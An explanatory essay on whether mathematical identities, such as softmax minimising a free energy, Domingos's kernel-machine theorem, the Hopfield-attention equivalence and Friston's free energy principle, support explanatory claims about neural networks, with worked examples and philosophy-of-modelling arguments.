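# When a mathematical identity justifies a claim about what a neural network is doing

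## What kinds of claim can a mathematical match support?

Researchers who study neural networks take much of their mathematics from physics and probability theory. When they find that a quantity inside a network obeys the same equation as the energy of a gas or the beliefs of an ideal reasoner, they sometimes say that the network "minimises free energy" or "performs Bayesian inference". The equation is usually correct, but researchers disagree about whether the description follows from it.

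*A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (Bethencourt de León and Holm, 2026) proves a proposition about attention under the heading "Softmax minimises the total free energy". Attention is the part of a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, that sets how much each piece of a text contributes to the processing of every other piece. On a descriptive reading, the heading means that, of all the ways to divide up attention, the one the network uses gives a certain formula its lowest value. On an explanatory reading, the network divides attention this way because something in it lowers free energy, so anyone who knows the free energy can work out how the network would behave after a change. A normative reading adds that this division is the right one by some standard of good reasoning or choice, and that the network works well for that reason.

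The proof establishes the descriptive reading and leaves the other two open. Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they explain brains. *On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues) sorts explanations in neuroscience into descriptive, mechanistic and normative ones, which answer "what", "how" and "why" questions.

### Networks and attention

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Activations vary with the input, but weights change only during training. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes training as starting from small random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change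 with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent does the same, but uses a small random set of examples at each step to estimate how the loss would change.

Attention works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A list of numbers represents each token, and two trained matrices (the query and key matrices) turn the lists for any pair of tokens into a score. The softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It divides each score by a constant called the "temperature", raises *e* to the power of each result, and divides each of these powers by their total. For example, if three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their shares at temperature 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A higher temperature makes the shares more equal, and a lower one gives the highest-scoring token a larger share. A third trained matrix, the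 value matrix, determines what each token passes on, which is weighted by the token's share.

Researchers call these shares "attention weights", although they are activations. The free energy in the disputed sentence is therefore not the loss. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights over many steps, whereas the proposition is about a single pass through one layer with fixed weights.

### Free energy in physics

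Helmholtz free energy is a quantity from nineteenth-century thermodynamics. It measures how much of a system's energy can do useful work at a fixed temperature and volume. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, give the example of molecules in a box. If they all move to the left, they can drive a turbine; if the same energy takes the form of random motion, only part of it is usable. The formula is

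F = U − TS

where U is the average energy, T the temperature and S the entropy, a measure of disorder. For a system that is in state *i* with probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, times a constant in physical units. The formula comes from counting. There is one way to put ten balls into the left of two buckets and there are 252 ways to put five in each, and with very many balls the logarithm of the count, per ball, approaches −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

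Making F small requires a tradeoff between low energy and high entropy. The distribution that minimizes F is the Gibbs distribution (or Boltzmann distribution), which gives a state with energy Eᵢ the probability exp(−Eᵢ/T)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof needs one more tool, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions p and q:

KL(p || q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

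It is the average extra information it takes to encode outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for q. It is never negative, it is zero only when p and q are the same, and it generally changes if p and q swap places. A few lines of algebra show that for any distribution p,

F(p) = −T ln Z + T × KL(p || Gibbs)

The first term does not depend on p, so F is lowest exactly where the divergence is zero. If each token's "energy" is minus its score, the Gibbs distribution becomes softmax, and the proposition contains nothing more. In the example above, the softmax shares have a free energy of −2.41, compared with −2.10 for an even split and −2.00 for putting everything on the top-scoring token.

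The physics of a gas, though, also includes an empirical law that a system left in contact with surroundings at temperature T settles into the Gibbs distribution. Experiments could have contradicted that law, and a system with energy flowing through it need not obey it. An ordinary transformer has no comparable settling process, because it computes softmax directly by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Bethencourt de León and Holm add such a process by letting the attention shares drift towards softmax over time, so that attention at any moment depends partly on earlier scores. This is a substantive claim about the system they built, but it does not apply to a standard attention layer, which has no such lag.

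A Gibbs distribution can also arise without heat. Gottwald and Braun describe throwing many dice and learning only that the average was two dots. The most typical spread of results with that average is a Gibbs distribution, with the number of dots in place of energy.

### Free energy in statistics

The second free energy belongs to the theory of inference. Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise probabilities for a hidden state *s* after an observation *o*:

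p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o)

Here p(s) is the prior, the probability of *s* before the observation, and p(s | o) is the posterior, the probability after it. Gottwald and Braun give the example of a farmer who infers soil quality from the harvest. Suppose the soil is equally likely to be good or poor, and a good harvest comes in 80% of years on good soil and 40% on poor soil. The overall probability of a good harvest is then 0.6. After seeing one, the farmer should put the probability of good soil at two thirds.

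With many hidden states, p(o) becomes a sum too large to compute. Variational inference gets round this with a trial distribution q(s), which a computer adjusts to make the variational free energy small:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL(q || posterior) − ln p(o)

E_q means the average under q. The second form follows from the first because p(o,s) is the posterior times p(o). Since the divergence cannot be negative, F is at least −ln p(o), which is called the "surprise" of the observation. F equals the surprise only when q is the posterior. In the farmer example, the surprise is 0.51. If the farmer ignored the harvest and kept q at fifty-fifty, F would be 0.57.

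The variational formula matches thermodynamics exactly. If we call −ln p(o,s) the energy and set the temperature to 1, the formula is average energy minus entropy, and the posterior is the Gibbs distribution for that energy. This match does not determine what the symbols stand for.

| | Thermodynamics | Variational inference | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are of | the system's own microscopic states | possible causes of the data | tokens in the text |
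| "Energy" | energy, in joules | −ln p(o,s), under a chosen model | minus the score |
| "Temperature" | what a thermometer measures | 1 | a design constant |
| Lowest F at | Gibbs distribution | posterior | softmax |

*Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* locates the difference in the first row. Thermodynamic entropy is uncertainty about a system's own state, while the information of interest in computation is about something else, which the system represents. The method's history supports this. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, traces it to Richard Feynman, who used it in 1972 to approximate the Helmholtz free energy of physical systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp brought the method into machine learning in 1993, keeping the mathematics without the physical quantity.

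Minimising a quantity is less significant in itself than it may seem. Gottwald and Braun point out that variational free energy is an error measure with its minimum at a known target, and that one could design many others with the same minimum. For example, the sum of squared differences between a set of shares and the softmax shares is also smallest at softmax, but nobody would conclude from this that attention "minimises squared error" in any interesting sense.

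A normative reading needs further assumptions, none of which follow from the softmax formula. Free energy can express a trade-off between the value of a decision and the resources used to reach it, and Gottwald and Braun review theories of limited rationality built on that idea. For this reading to hold, the scores have to measure something worth having, and the entropy term has to measure resources the system really uses. Even the form of that term rests on the assumption that a decision uses the same total resources whether it takes one step or several.

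### Structure and interpretation

Andrews has a general account of what went missing between Feynman and machine learning. A scientific model, on this account, has two parts: a mathematical structure, and an interpretation (Andrews's word is "construal") that ties the symbols to things in the world. The structure alone is neither true nor false. Andrews argues this about the free energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that one can describe any system that persists as minimising variational free energy, but the standard example is older and simpler:

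dx/dt = ax − bxy
dy/dt = cxy − dy

These are the Lotka–Volterra equations. Alfred Lotka proposed a system of this kind in 1910 for chemical reactions that speed themselves up, with x and y as concentrations. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equations of the same form for fish in the Adriatic, with x as prey and y as predators. Fishing had nearly stopped during the First World War, and predators had flourished.

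The equations account for that under the second interpretation. Over a full cycle, the average number of prey is d/c and the average number of predators is a/b. Fishing removes some of both, which lowers a and raises d, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators on average. Stopping fishing has the opposite effect. Catch records could have contradicted this claim about fish, and success with the chemistry could not have settled it.

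Andrews calls the typical mistake reification, which means treating a feature of the mathematics, or a meaning left over from its first use, as a feature of the new subject. The word "energy" in "attention free energy" makes this mistake easy to make. But Knuuttila and Loettgers argue in *Magnetized Memories* that concepts carried over with a formula can also guide research in the new field, as they did when neuroscience adopted the Ising model of magnetism.

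In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse made a related distinction between formal and material analogy. Two systems are formally analogous when both are interpretations of the same mathematics, as with a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*. A material analogy rests on resemblances that people can observe without a theory, such as the one between echoes and reflections. Hesse held that an argument from analogy needs both material resemblance and a causal connection between the features it starts from and the feature being inferred. The second requirement matters more here, because the same equation can hold exactly in two systems with different underlying causes.

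Both demands are probably too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that formal analogies alone have led to important results in physics, and that Benjamin Franklin had a good argument that lightning would be drawn to metal points before anyone knew of a causal link. But Franklin then called for an experiment to test it. An analogy can make a hypothesis worth testing, but it can also fail. Physicists modelled heat as a fluid with great success until they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

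### What would make the claim wrong?

An equation can thus be true by definition or make an empirical claim, and you can't always tell which from its form. By Ohm's law, the voltage along a wire equals the current times the resistance. If "resistance" is defined as voltage divided by current, this is an identity, and no measurement could contradict it. The empirical law is that the resistance stays the same when the current changes, which holds for a copper wire at steady temperature but not for the filament of a light bulb. Calling an equation a law doesn't make it empirical either. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law* (Frank, 2025) derives a single equation that covers natural selection, Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent, and describes it as "not an empirical hypothesis" but a way of dividing change into parts.

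Approximations fall between identities and laws, and hold under stated assumptions. In *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) offer one for attention that makes a stronger claim than the softmax proposition. They treat each token as a particle that springs pull towards the others, and show that an attention layer moves a token by one step of gradient descent on the Helmholtz free energy. This holds exactly only if the token and its transformed neighbours are all the same distance from the origin and the value matrix is a fixed multiple of the product of the query and key matrices. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that real layers do not constrain the value matrix this way, and suggest that the freedom may allow a better path. That may be so, but dropping the constraint removes the part of the claim that somebody could check. The paper also fits linear attention,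 which has no softmax, by choosing a different energy and a different overall function to minimise. Such a flexible framework is useful for designing new kinds of attention, which the paper goes on to do, but it is weak evidence about what the existing kind is doing.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a physics-like "learning mechanics", with calculations that closely predict experiments and assumptions that researchers have tested well. To get from an identity to a theory of that kind, a researcher has to add at least one claim that could turn out to be false.

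One possible addition is a quantity that can be measured independently. A physicist can measure the temperature of a gas with a thermometer, without first assuming the Gibbs distribution. Attention has no comparable way to measure temperature, and two papers assign different temperatures to the same layer. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) takes the unscaled query-key score as the energy, which makes the temperature the square root of the number of entries in the key, or 8 for a key with 64 entries. Bethencourt de León and Holm divide by that square root when they define the score, so the temperature of a standard layer is 1. Both choices give the same attention shares, but with 64 entries the free energies differ by a factor of eight. Both are valid because only the ratio of energy to temperature affects what the network does.

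The second option is a restriction on what can happen, such as the tie between the matrices in Ren and colleagues' theorem, which anyone with a trained model can look for. The third is a prediction about an intervention, like Volterra's about fishing, provided that it does not already follow from the definitions. Raising the temperature evens out attention, but this does not test the free energy account because it follows directly from the softmax formula. A prediction of how much worse the model would then be at predicting text would be a real test, but the proposition does not provide one.

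A formula may predict successfully even when the process it was built to describe is absent. In *Model Transfer in Science*, Herfeld reports an argument by the philosopher Paul Humphreys about networks in which a few nodes have a huge number of links and the link counts follow a power law. This pattern can arise because new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many links, but other processes can produce it too, so the pattern alone does not show that this one was at work. Humphreys argues that borrowing the formula is justified only if the assumptions used to build it hold in the new case.

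Researchers guard against this mistake with a null model, a simple alternative that would produce the same measured pattern without the proposed cause. For attention, the obvious null model is an untrained transformer with random weights. Its softmax shares minimise the free energy exactly as well as those of a trained language model.

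## What does an identity that holds for every network tell us?

The untrained transformer does just as well because the proof doesn't depend on training. By the definition of softmax, each token's score equals T ln π + T ln Z, where π is the token's softmax share. Substituting this into the free energy gives the earlier formula, which is the minimum, −T ln Z, plus T times the KL divergence from softmax.

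The proof requires only a layer that applies softmax to a set of scores. The scores could come from a trained model, a model with random weights, or a random number generator.

A low free energy also doesn't mean that attention is going to the right token. Suppose the first token is the one that matters, and a badly trained layer gives the three tokens scores of 0, 1 and 2 instead of the 2, 1 and 0 in the earlier example. Most of the attention now goes to the wrong token, but the minimum free energy is still −2.41. Adding 5 to every score, which a network can do by adding the same vector to every key, lowers the minimum to −7.41 without changing how the attention is divided. The scores contain what a model has learned about where to attend, and the identity takes them as given.

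### Do successive layers share one energy?

A stronger claim is that successive layers of a transformer move the tokens down a single energy. This could be false, and there are reasons to doubt it. Each layer has its own query and key matrices, and therefore its own energy, so a step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next layer's. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and is not covered by the softmax identity. Three recent papers start from the identity and add different things to it.

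Ren and colleagues add the gradient step described earlier, with its restrictions on the matrices. They acknowledge that the description fits less well when each layer has its own parameters, and suggest that a shared energy better suits "looped" transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Even in a looped transformer, the tokens that pull on a given token move at every pass, so the energy that token is descending changes too. One could test the idea by fixing an energy function, recording the tokens after each pass, and checking whether the energy falls further in a trained looped network than in one with random weights.

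Their experiments instead test whether this view of attention leads to better designs. If attention is plain gradient descent, improved versions of gradient descent might improve attention. They trained GPT-style models of 30 to 160 million parameters on a million text samples and tracked the loss on held-out text. A version with momentum, which carries part of the earlier layers' updates forward, learned faster than standard attention at every size, and Nesterov's refinement of it learned fastest. A version based on Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the energy, did consistently worse, but a lighter form of it did about as well as standard attention.

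This is some evidence for the designs but little for the claim about ordinary attention. The momentum recipe never computes a free energy. It treats whatever a layer outputs as the gradient, and Ren and colleagues do the same with the feed-forward outputs, for which they have no energy. The gain may simply come from giving information another route between layers.

*Latent Object Permanence* adds a story about depth. On this account, attention becomes sharper in later layers, as if the model were cooling, until its internal states change from a "liquid" to a "solid" phase. The paper's main measurement is a sparsity score for the list of numbers that represents a token:

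Ω = 1 − (sum of absolute values) / (√d × length)

Here d is the number of entries, and the length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Ω is 0 when all entries have the same size and close to 1 when a single entry dominates. Ω jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 around 42% of the way through the layers in a 30-billion-parameter model, and rose from about 0.63 to 0.81 in an 11-billion-parameter model. It stayed below 0.75 in smaller models.

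The jump may well be real, but the softmax identity can't account for it, because the identity holds before the jump, after it, and in the small models that never reach the "solid" range. The cooling hypothesis could account for the jump if queries and keys grew longer with depth, which would spread the scores out. But the paper offers this only as a conditional and reports no measurement of free energy.

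The paper also borrows renormalisation from physics, where it is used to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales. It assumes that, over some range of layers, each layer multiplies lengths in certain directions by at most q, where q is below one. It then proves that variation in those directions is multiplied by at most q² per layer, apart from any noise the layers add. The proof is fine, but the result follows almost directly from the assumption. A measured fall in the effective number of dimensions is consistent with the assumption, but the paper notes that the same fall would appear if tokens clustered around a few prototypes. A comparison with untrained networks of the same shape would have helped, but the paper reports none.

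Bethencourt de León and Holm depart furthest from ordinary transformers. They let attention lag behind the scores, give the tokens momentum, and use the slope of the free energy as a force on the tokens. They prove that kinetic energy plus free energy never increases in this system. The free energy alone can still rise, because moving the tokens changes the scores even while the shares stay fixed. A shared energy exists here because they built the model around one, with the same matrices throughout. The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes simulations to compare the model with a version in which attention follows the scores instantly. These would at least show what the lag does.

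### Attention as memory retrieval

An older result gives attention an energy of a different kind. A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, is a model of memory that stores patterns and recovers one of them from a damaged copy. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a modern version with stored patterns xᵢ, a current state ξ and the energy

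E(ξ) = −T ln Σ exp(xᵢ·ξ/T) + ½ ξ·ξ + constant

The first term is the minimum free energy −T ln Z again, with the match between a pattern and the state as the score. The second stops the state from growing without limit. Each update replaces the state with an average of the stored patterns, weighted by their softmax shares. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates lower the energy to a stationary value, and that a single update nearly recovers a pattern well separated from the others.

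If the keys are the stored patterns and the query is the state, the update is the calculation that attention performs, apart from the value matrix. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) spells out when the match is exact: the layer must have a single attention head (most have several, each with its own matrices), and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values must leave their inputs unchanged.

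The convergence theorems carry over to transformers less well than the formula does. They concern repeated updates with fixed patterns, whereas a standard transformer performs one update per layer, and the next layer has new matrices and new keys. The residual connection also adds the output of attention to the token instead of replacing it. If the state is already at a minimum of E, a Hopfield network would leave it there, but a residual connection would add a second copy, which doubles the state's length and moves it off the minimum.

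Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the token's length fixed. This makes the squared term constant, so adding the average becomes the downhill step. The same softmax average can therefore give a downhill step on either of two energies, depending on whether the layer replaces the token with the average or adds the average to it. Someone who knows only that a network computes softmax can't tell which energy, if any, is relevant.

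Ramsauer and colleagues did use the equivalence to ask an empirical question about trained models. In their theory, a state can settle near one pattern, near the average of a few similar patterns, or near the average of all of them. They examined BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, and counted the smallest number of tokens that together received 90% of each head's attention. In the lower layers, many heads averaged over more than half of the tokens. In the last layers, the typical head needed between 1/32 and 1/8 of them. These results could have turned out differently, but the count uses only the attention shares, so it would stand even without the Hopfield description.

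### Is every trained model a kernel machine?

Unlike the free energy identity, a second well-known identity is about training, but it has the same limitation. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) drew a strong conclusion from it about how deep learning works.

A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input x with the training examples xᵢ:

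y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The kernel K measures similarity, and training sets the numbers aᵢ and b. An estate agent does something like this when pricing a house by looking up similar houses and giving the most similar ones the most weight.

To derive the theorem, suppose that gradient descent takes very small steps, so that the weights w change smoothly at the rate −∇L, where L is the total loss over the training examples. By the chain rule, the output for any input x changes at the rate

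dy(x)/dt = ∇y(x) · dw/dt = −Σ Lᵢ′ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ)

All gradients are with respect to the weights, and Lᵢ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for example i. The product ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) is called the tangent kernel, Kₜ(x, xᵢ). It is large when a change of weights that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

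y(x) = y₀(x) − Σ ∫ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where y₀ is the untrained model. Domingos then defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of Kₜ over training. Multiplying and dividing each term by it puts the equation in the form of a kernel machine, with b = y₀(x) and

aᵢ = −∫ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

But x appears on the right-hand side, so aᵢ is not a fixed number. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof and argues that the aᵢ still play a role similar to that of the weights in an ordinary kernel machine.

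The difference matters because a training example can have different coefficients for two test inputs that have the same path kernel with it. For example, suppose the example's Lᵢ′ shrinks steadily from −1 to 0 during training. If one test input is similar to the example only in the first half of training, and another is equally similar to it but only in the second half, both have the same path kernel with the example. Yet the coefficient is 0.75 for the first test input and 0.25 for the second. In an ordinary kernel machine, an example contributes equally to the predictions for any two inputs that are equally similar to it.

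If the coefficients can depend on the test input, the form of the equation also rules nothing out, because any function can be written that way with almost any kernel. All but one of the coefficients can be set to zero, and the remaining one can be chosen at each x to make the sum equal the function's value. Domingos's theorem says more than this, because it specifies how to compute the coefficients. But computing them requires the entire history of training, so the network has to be trained before anyone can write down the kernel machine it is claimed to be.

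Domingos notes that moving the loss derivative into the kernel makes the coefficients constant, with every one equal to −1. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) proves a version in which each coefficient is plus or minus one, provided that the loss derivative for each example keeps the same sign throughout training. With squared error, this condition fails as soon as a prediction overshoots its target. In both versions, the kernel contains the record of the model's errors, so the dependence on training has moved from the coefficients into the kernel.

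Domingos concludes that the theorem "casts doubt" on the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data. On this reading, a network only selects from features that its architecture fixed in advance, namely the gradients of its output. This doesn't follow, because the gradients depend on the current weights, which change during training. The equation holds whether the network builds new representations, which changes its tangent kernel, or builds none and the kernel stays the same. To find out which happened, one has to measure the kernel.

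### When the kernel stays fixed

Two years earlier, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had proved a result that does restrict how the tangent kernel can behave (*Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2018). In a network of ordinary size, the kernel is random at the start, because the weights are, and it changes during training. They showed that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel comes to depend only on the network's depth, its activation function and the spread of its initial weights, and it stays the same throughout training.

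One can therefore calculate the kernel before training and predict the result. With squared error and a single training example x₁, the output for any x at time t is

yₜ(x) = y₀(x) + [K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁)] × (1 − exp(−K(x₁, x₁)t)) × (target − y₀(x₁))

if the learning rate is 1. Suppose that the target is 1, both outputs start at 0, K(x₁, x₁) is 1 and K(x, x₁) is 0.5. At time 1 the output should be 0.63 for the training example and 0.32 for the other input, and in the end the two should reach 1 and 0.5. With many examples the single exponential becomes a matrix one. The network then learns some patterns in the data faster than others, in an order that the kernel determines, and Jacot and colleagues use this to motivate stopping training early.

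Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, compared such predictions with real networks of finite width and found close agreement across several architectures. They also measured how much the kernel changed. In networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits, the relative change shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the width. A kernel that kept changing at large widths would have counted against the theory.

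The fixed-kernel theory can also be false of a given network. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, point out that the best practical networks consistently outperform the matching fixed-kernel methods by a wide margin, which indicates that the networks' kernels change substantially during training. The theory therefore describes very wide networks well but many networks that people use poorly. Domingos's equation is true of both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

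Lee and colleagues' paper also gives a reason for caution about calling training "Bayesian". When many infinitely wide networks are trained from different random starting weights, their predictions follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If training changes only the last layer, this distribution is the exact Bayesian posterior, with the functions that untrained networks compute as the prior. If training changes all the layers, the formulas look much alike, but in general the distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. A Gaussian distribution and a similar formula are therefore not enough to show that training is Bayesian.

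### What an identity is still good for

None of this makes identities useless. They can suggest designs, make new calculations possible and raise questions that nobody had thought to ask.

The Hopfield equivalence has been the most productive source of designs among the examples here. Ramsauer and colleagues turned their memory model into new network layers and tested them on a range of tasks. One task was to tell a person's immune status from about 300,000 immune receptor sequences, only a few of which matter. On real data the Hopfield-based method scored 0.832 and the runner-up 0.825, each with an uncertainty of 0.022, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 75 small datasets the new layers had the best average rank, though their lead over support vector machines, a standard type of kernel machine, was not statistically significant. The layers set records on three of four other benchmarks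 and did clearly worse than older methods on the fourth. These results are respectable, but they would be just as respectable if nobody had noticed the connection with attention, so they don't bear on what attention in a language model is doing.

Standard attention matches a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) drops the limit and derives a new attention layer for transformers from the general case. This is a sensible way to use an identity, because the limit is an assumption one can vary, and experiments can then show whether varying it helps.

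The path kernel is more useful for calculation because it splits a prediction into contributions from individual training examples, which people often want to know. Domingos's proof covers only very small training steps, but *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for classifiers trained with steps of ordinary size and computes it for realistic networks to machine precision. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to optimisers that practitioners use, such as Adam, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the learning rate.

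These contributions describe exactly the training run that took place. If an example contributes 0.2 to a prediction, removing it wouldn't necessarily lower the prediction by 0.2, because the weights would follow a different path and every other contribution would change as well. To find out what a different run would have produced, one has to carry out that run or add an assumption, such as a fixed kernel.

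*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) used the theorem to ask how a network behaves far from its training data. If a prediction is a sum of similarities to training examples, what happens when none of those examples is similar to the new input? Guo and colleagues report that networks extrapolated perfectly in simple cases and failed in more complex ones. In small experiments, they compared the gradients at new inputs with those at the training inputs and found that a mismatch was a sign that the network would fail. The theorem gave them a reason to compare gradients, but they needed the experiments to show that a mismatch signals failure.

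## Does the free energy principle explain anything if it cannot be false?

Softmax minimises a free energy in every transformer, but the free energy principle covers anything that persists, from a bacterium to a brain. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who proposed the principle, such things minimise variational free energy, and by doing so they infer what lies outside them from the effects on their boundaries.

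*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) divides the history of the principle into two phases. In 2006 Friston and two co-authors proposed it as a theory of the brain. They argued informally that an animal survives only if it stays within a narrow range of states, so it has to avoid surprising ones, and that because surprise is hard to compute, the brain lowers free energy instead. From about 2013 Friston developed a formal argument about random motion, which applies to far more than brains. The dispute over whether the principle can be false is mostly about the formal version.

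### From random motion to beliefs

The argument starts with a list of numbers, x, that describes an organism and its surroundings together. They change according to

dx/dt = f(x) + noise

where f(x) is the average rate of change in state x. The noise is Gaussian, has no memory, and has variance 2Γ. After long enough the system reaches a steady state. It keeps moving, but the probability p\*(x) of finding it in any given state stops changing. Millidge and colleagues compare this to coffee that someone keeps stirring after the cream has spread evenly. The mixture stays the same while the liquid goes round.

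A theorem then rewrites the average motion in terms of surprise, −ln p\*(x):

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇[−ln p\*(x)]

The formula needs a correction if Q varies from state to state. The Γ part moves the system downhill on surprise, while the Q part moves it around at constant surprise, like the stirring. Suppose a body's temperature drifts back towards its usual value at a rate of half the gap per hour, and Γ is 0.5. The steady state is then a bell curve with variance 1. The surprise at a gap of x is x²/2 plus a constant, so its slope is x. Multiplying the slope by Γ gives x/2, the drift we started with.

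Minimising surprise is less of an achievement than it sounds, because surprise is defined by the system's steady state, which is determined by its drift and noise. The states a system tends towards are unsurprising because it tends towards them. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) acknowledges that the truism behind its mathematics is that on average "systems will do what it is that they do on average".

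The next step separates the organism from its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of boundary states b that makes the internal states i and the external states e independent once b is known:

p\*(e, i | b) = p\*(e | b) p\*(i | b)

For a bacterium, the internal states might be the chemistry of the cell, and the blanket might be its membrane and flagella. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside affects directly, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. With some further restrictions on Q, the internal and active states move downhill on the surprise of the organism's own states, averaged over the external states.

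The last step introduces beliefs. Each state of the boundary has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If a function σ maps the first to the second, the internal state can represent a probability distribution q over external states. Suppose a rock meets the conditions, and that when its surface is 5 degrees warmer than usual, its core is most likely 2.5 degrees warmer and the air 4 degrees warmer, with other temperatures in proportion. Then σ multiplies the core's difference from its usual temperature by 1.6 to get the air's, and the core's temperature "encodes a belief" about the air. But this multiplication is done by an observer with two thermometers, not by anything in the rock.

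Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, define q as the true distribution of external states given the sensory ones. The free energy has the same form as in the farmer's harvest example:

F = KL(q || p\*(e | organism's states)) − ln p\*(organism's states)

Millidge and colleagues define q so that the divergence is zero and F equals the surprise. A system that moves downhill on surprise therefore also moves downhill on free energy, and its motion can be called inference. They admit that this may look like "a mathematical sleight of hand". They also derive a version in which q is a bell curve centred on the most likely external state, but it needs more assumptions, and researchers in the field dispute at least one of them.

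| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Change is average motion plus memoryless noise | assumption |
| Organism and surroundings share a steady state | assumption |
| Average motion goes down or around surprise | theorem |
| Inside and outside are independent given the boundary | definition of a "thing"; assumption about any actual thing |
| Internal and active states go down the organism's own surprise | theorem, with restrictions on Q |
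| A function σ links the likeliest inside and outside states | assumption |
| The internal state stands for a belief q | definition |
| Free energy equals surprise | follows from the definition of q |

### What follows from a near-tautology?

Friston and colleagues introduce the principle as "so simple that it is (almost) tautological". In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks this means it cannot explain brains. He objects, for example, to saying that an agent learns an internal model of its environment in order to minimise free energy, a kind of claim common in the literature. The principle applies to every living thing by definition, but a particular organism might not learn a model.

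Byrnes imagines a very simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. It would have no need to learn and no machinery for learning, yet the free energy principle would apply to it as much as to a human. So the principle can't imply that organisms learn. Byrnes compares the mistake of thinking it does to claiming that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, a formulation of physics that applies to everything.

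The formal argument supports this. In a uniform environment the most likely external state is always the same, so σ maps every internal state of the organism to that one external state. Millidge and colleagues list invertibility as a condition on σ, which would mean the theorem doesn't apply to the organism. Without that condition, the organism has a "belief" that never changes, so there is no learning in either case.

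"Model" also has a very weak meaning here. Ramstead and colleagues say that anything coupled to another thing holds a model of it in a "very trivial sense", because the state of one provides an estimate of the state of the other. In this sense, even a rock holds a model of its surroundings. Neuroscientists who look for a model in the cortex usually mean something the brain has learned and can use to plan. Byrnes makes a similar distinction between a thermostat, which "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense of maintaining it, and a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one.

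Byrnes doesn't think a tautology has to be useless. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, yet it took centuries to prove. Byrnes judges the free energy principle by whether it makes anything easier to work out. As a test, Byrnes asks what would happen to a heater controlled by a thermostat if the thermostat's spring were sticky, if two thermostats both had to switch on before the heater did, or if the heater could start only once an hour. Anyone who thinks of the device as a feedback loop can answer quickly. Someone who thinks of it as a system that predicts a constant temperature and acts to make the prediction come true would probably have to go back to the feedback loop to answer.

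*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that control theory suits systems that engineers have designed but is a less complete guide to brains and trained neural networks. It adds that a general framework could be useful for discussing agents whose design nobody knows yet. That is a reasonable case for a shared vocabulary. But for Byrnes's example of a lizard that moves between warm and cool spots, the reply says researchers should choose between algorithms by testing which one better predicts the lizard's behaviour. The principle can't settle that choice, since it applies whichever algorithm the lizard uses.

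### Is it like the principle of least action?

Defenders of the free energy principle often reply that it is a principle, not a theory. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) says that only a theory connects its mathematics to things people can observe, a distinction much like the one Andrews makes between structure and interpretation. Gershman finds the idea unobjectionable as a principle, but says that as a theory it has no fixed set of distinctive claims, because its claims change with the assumptions researchers add.

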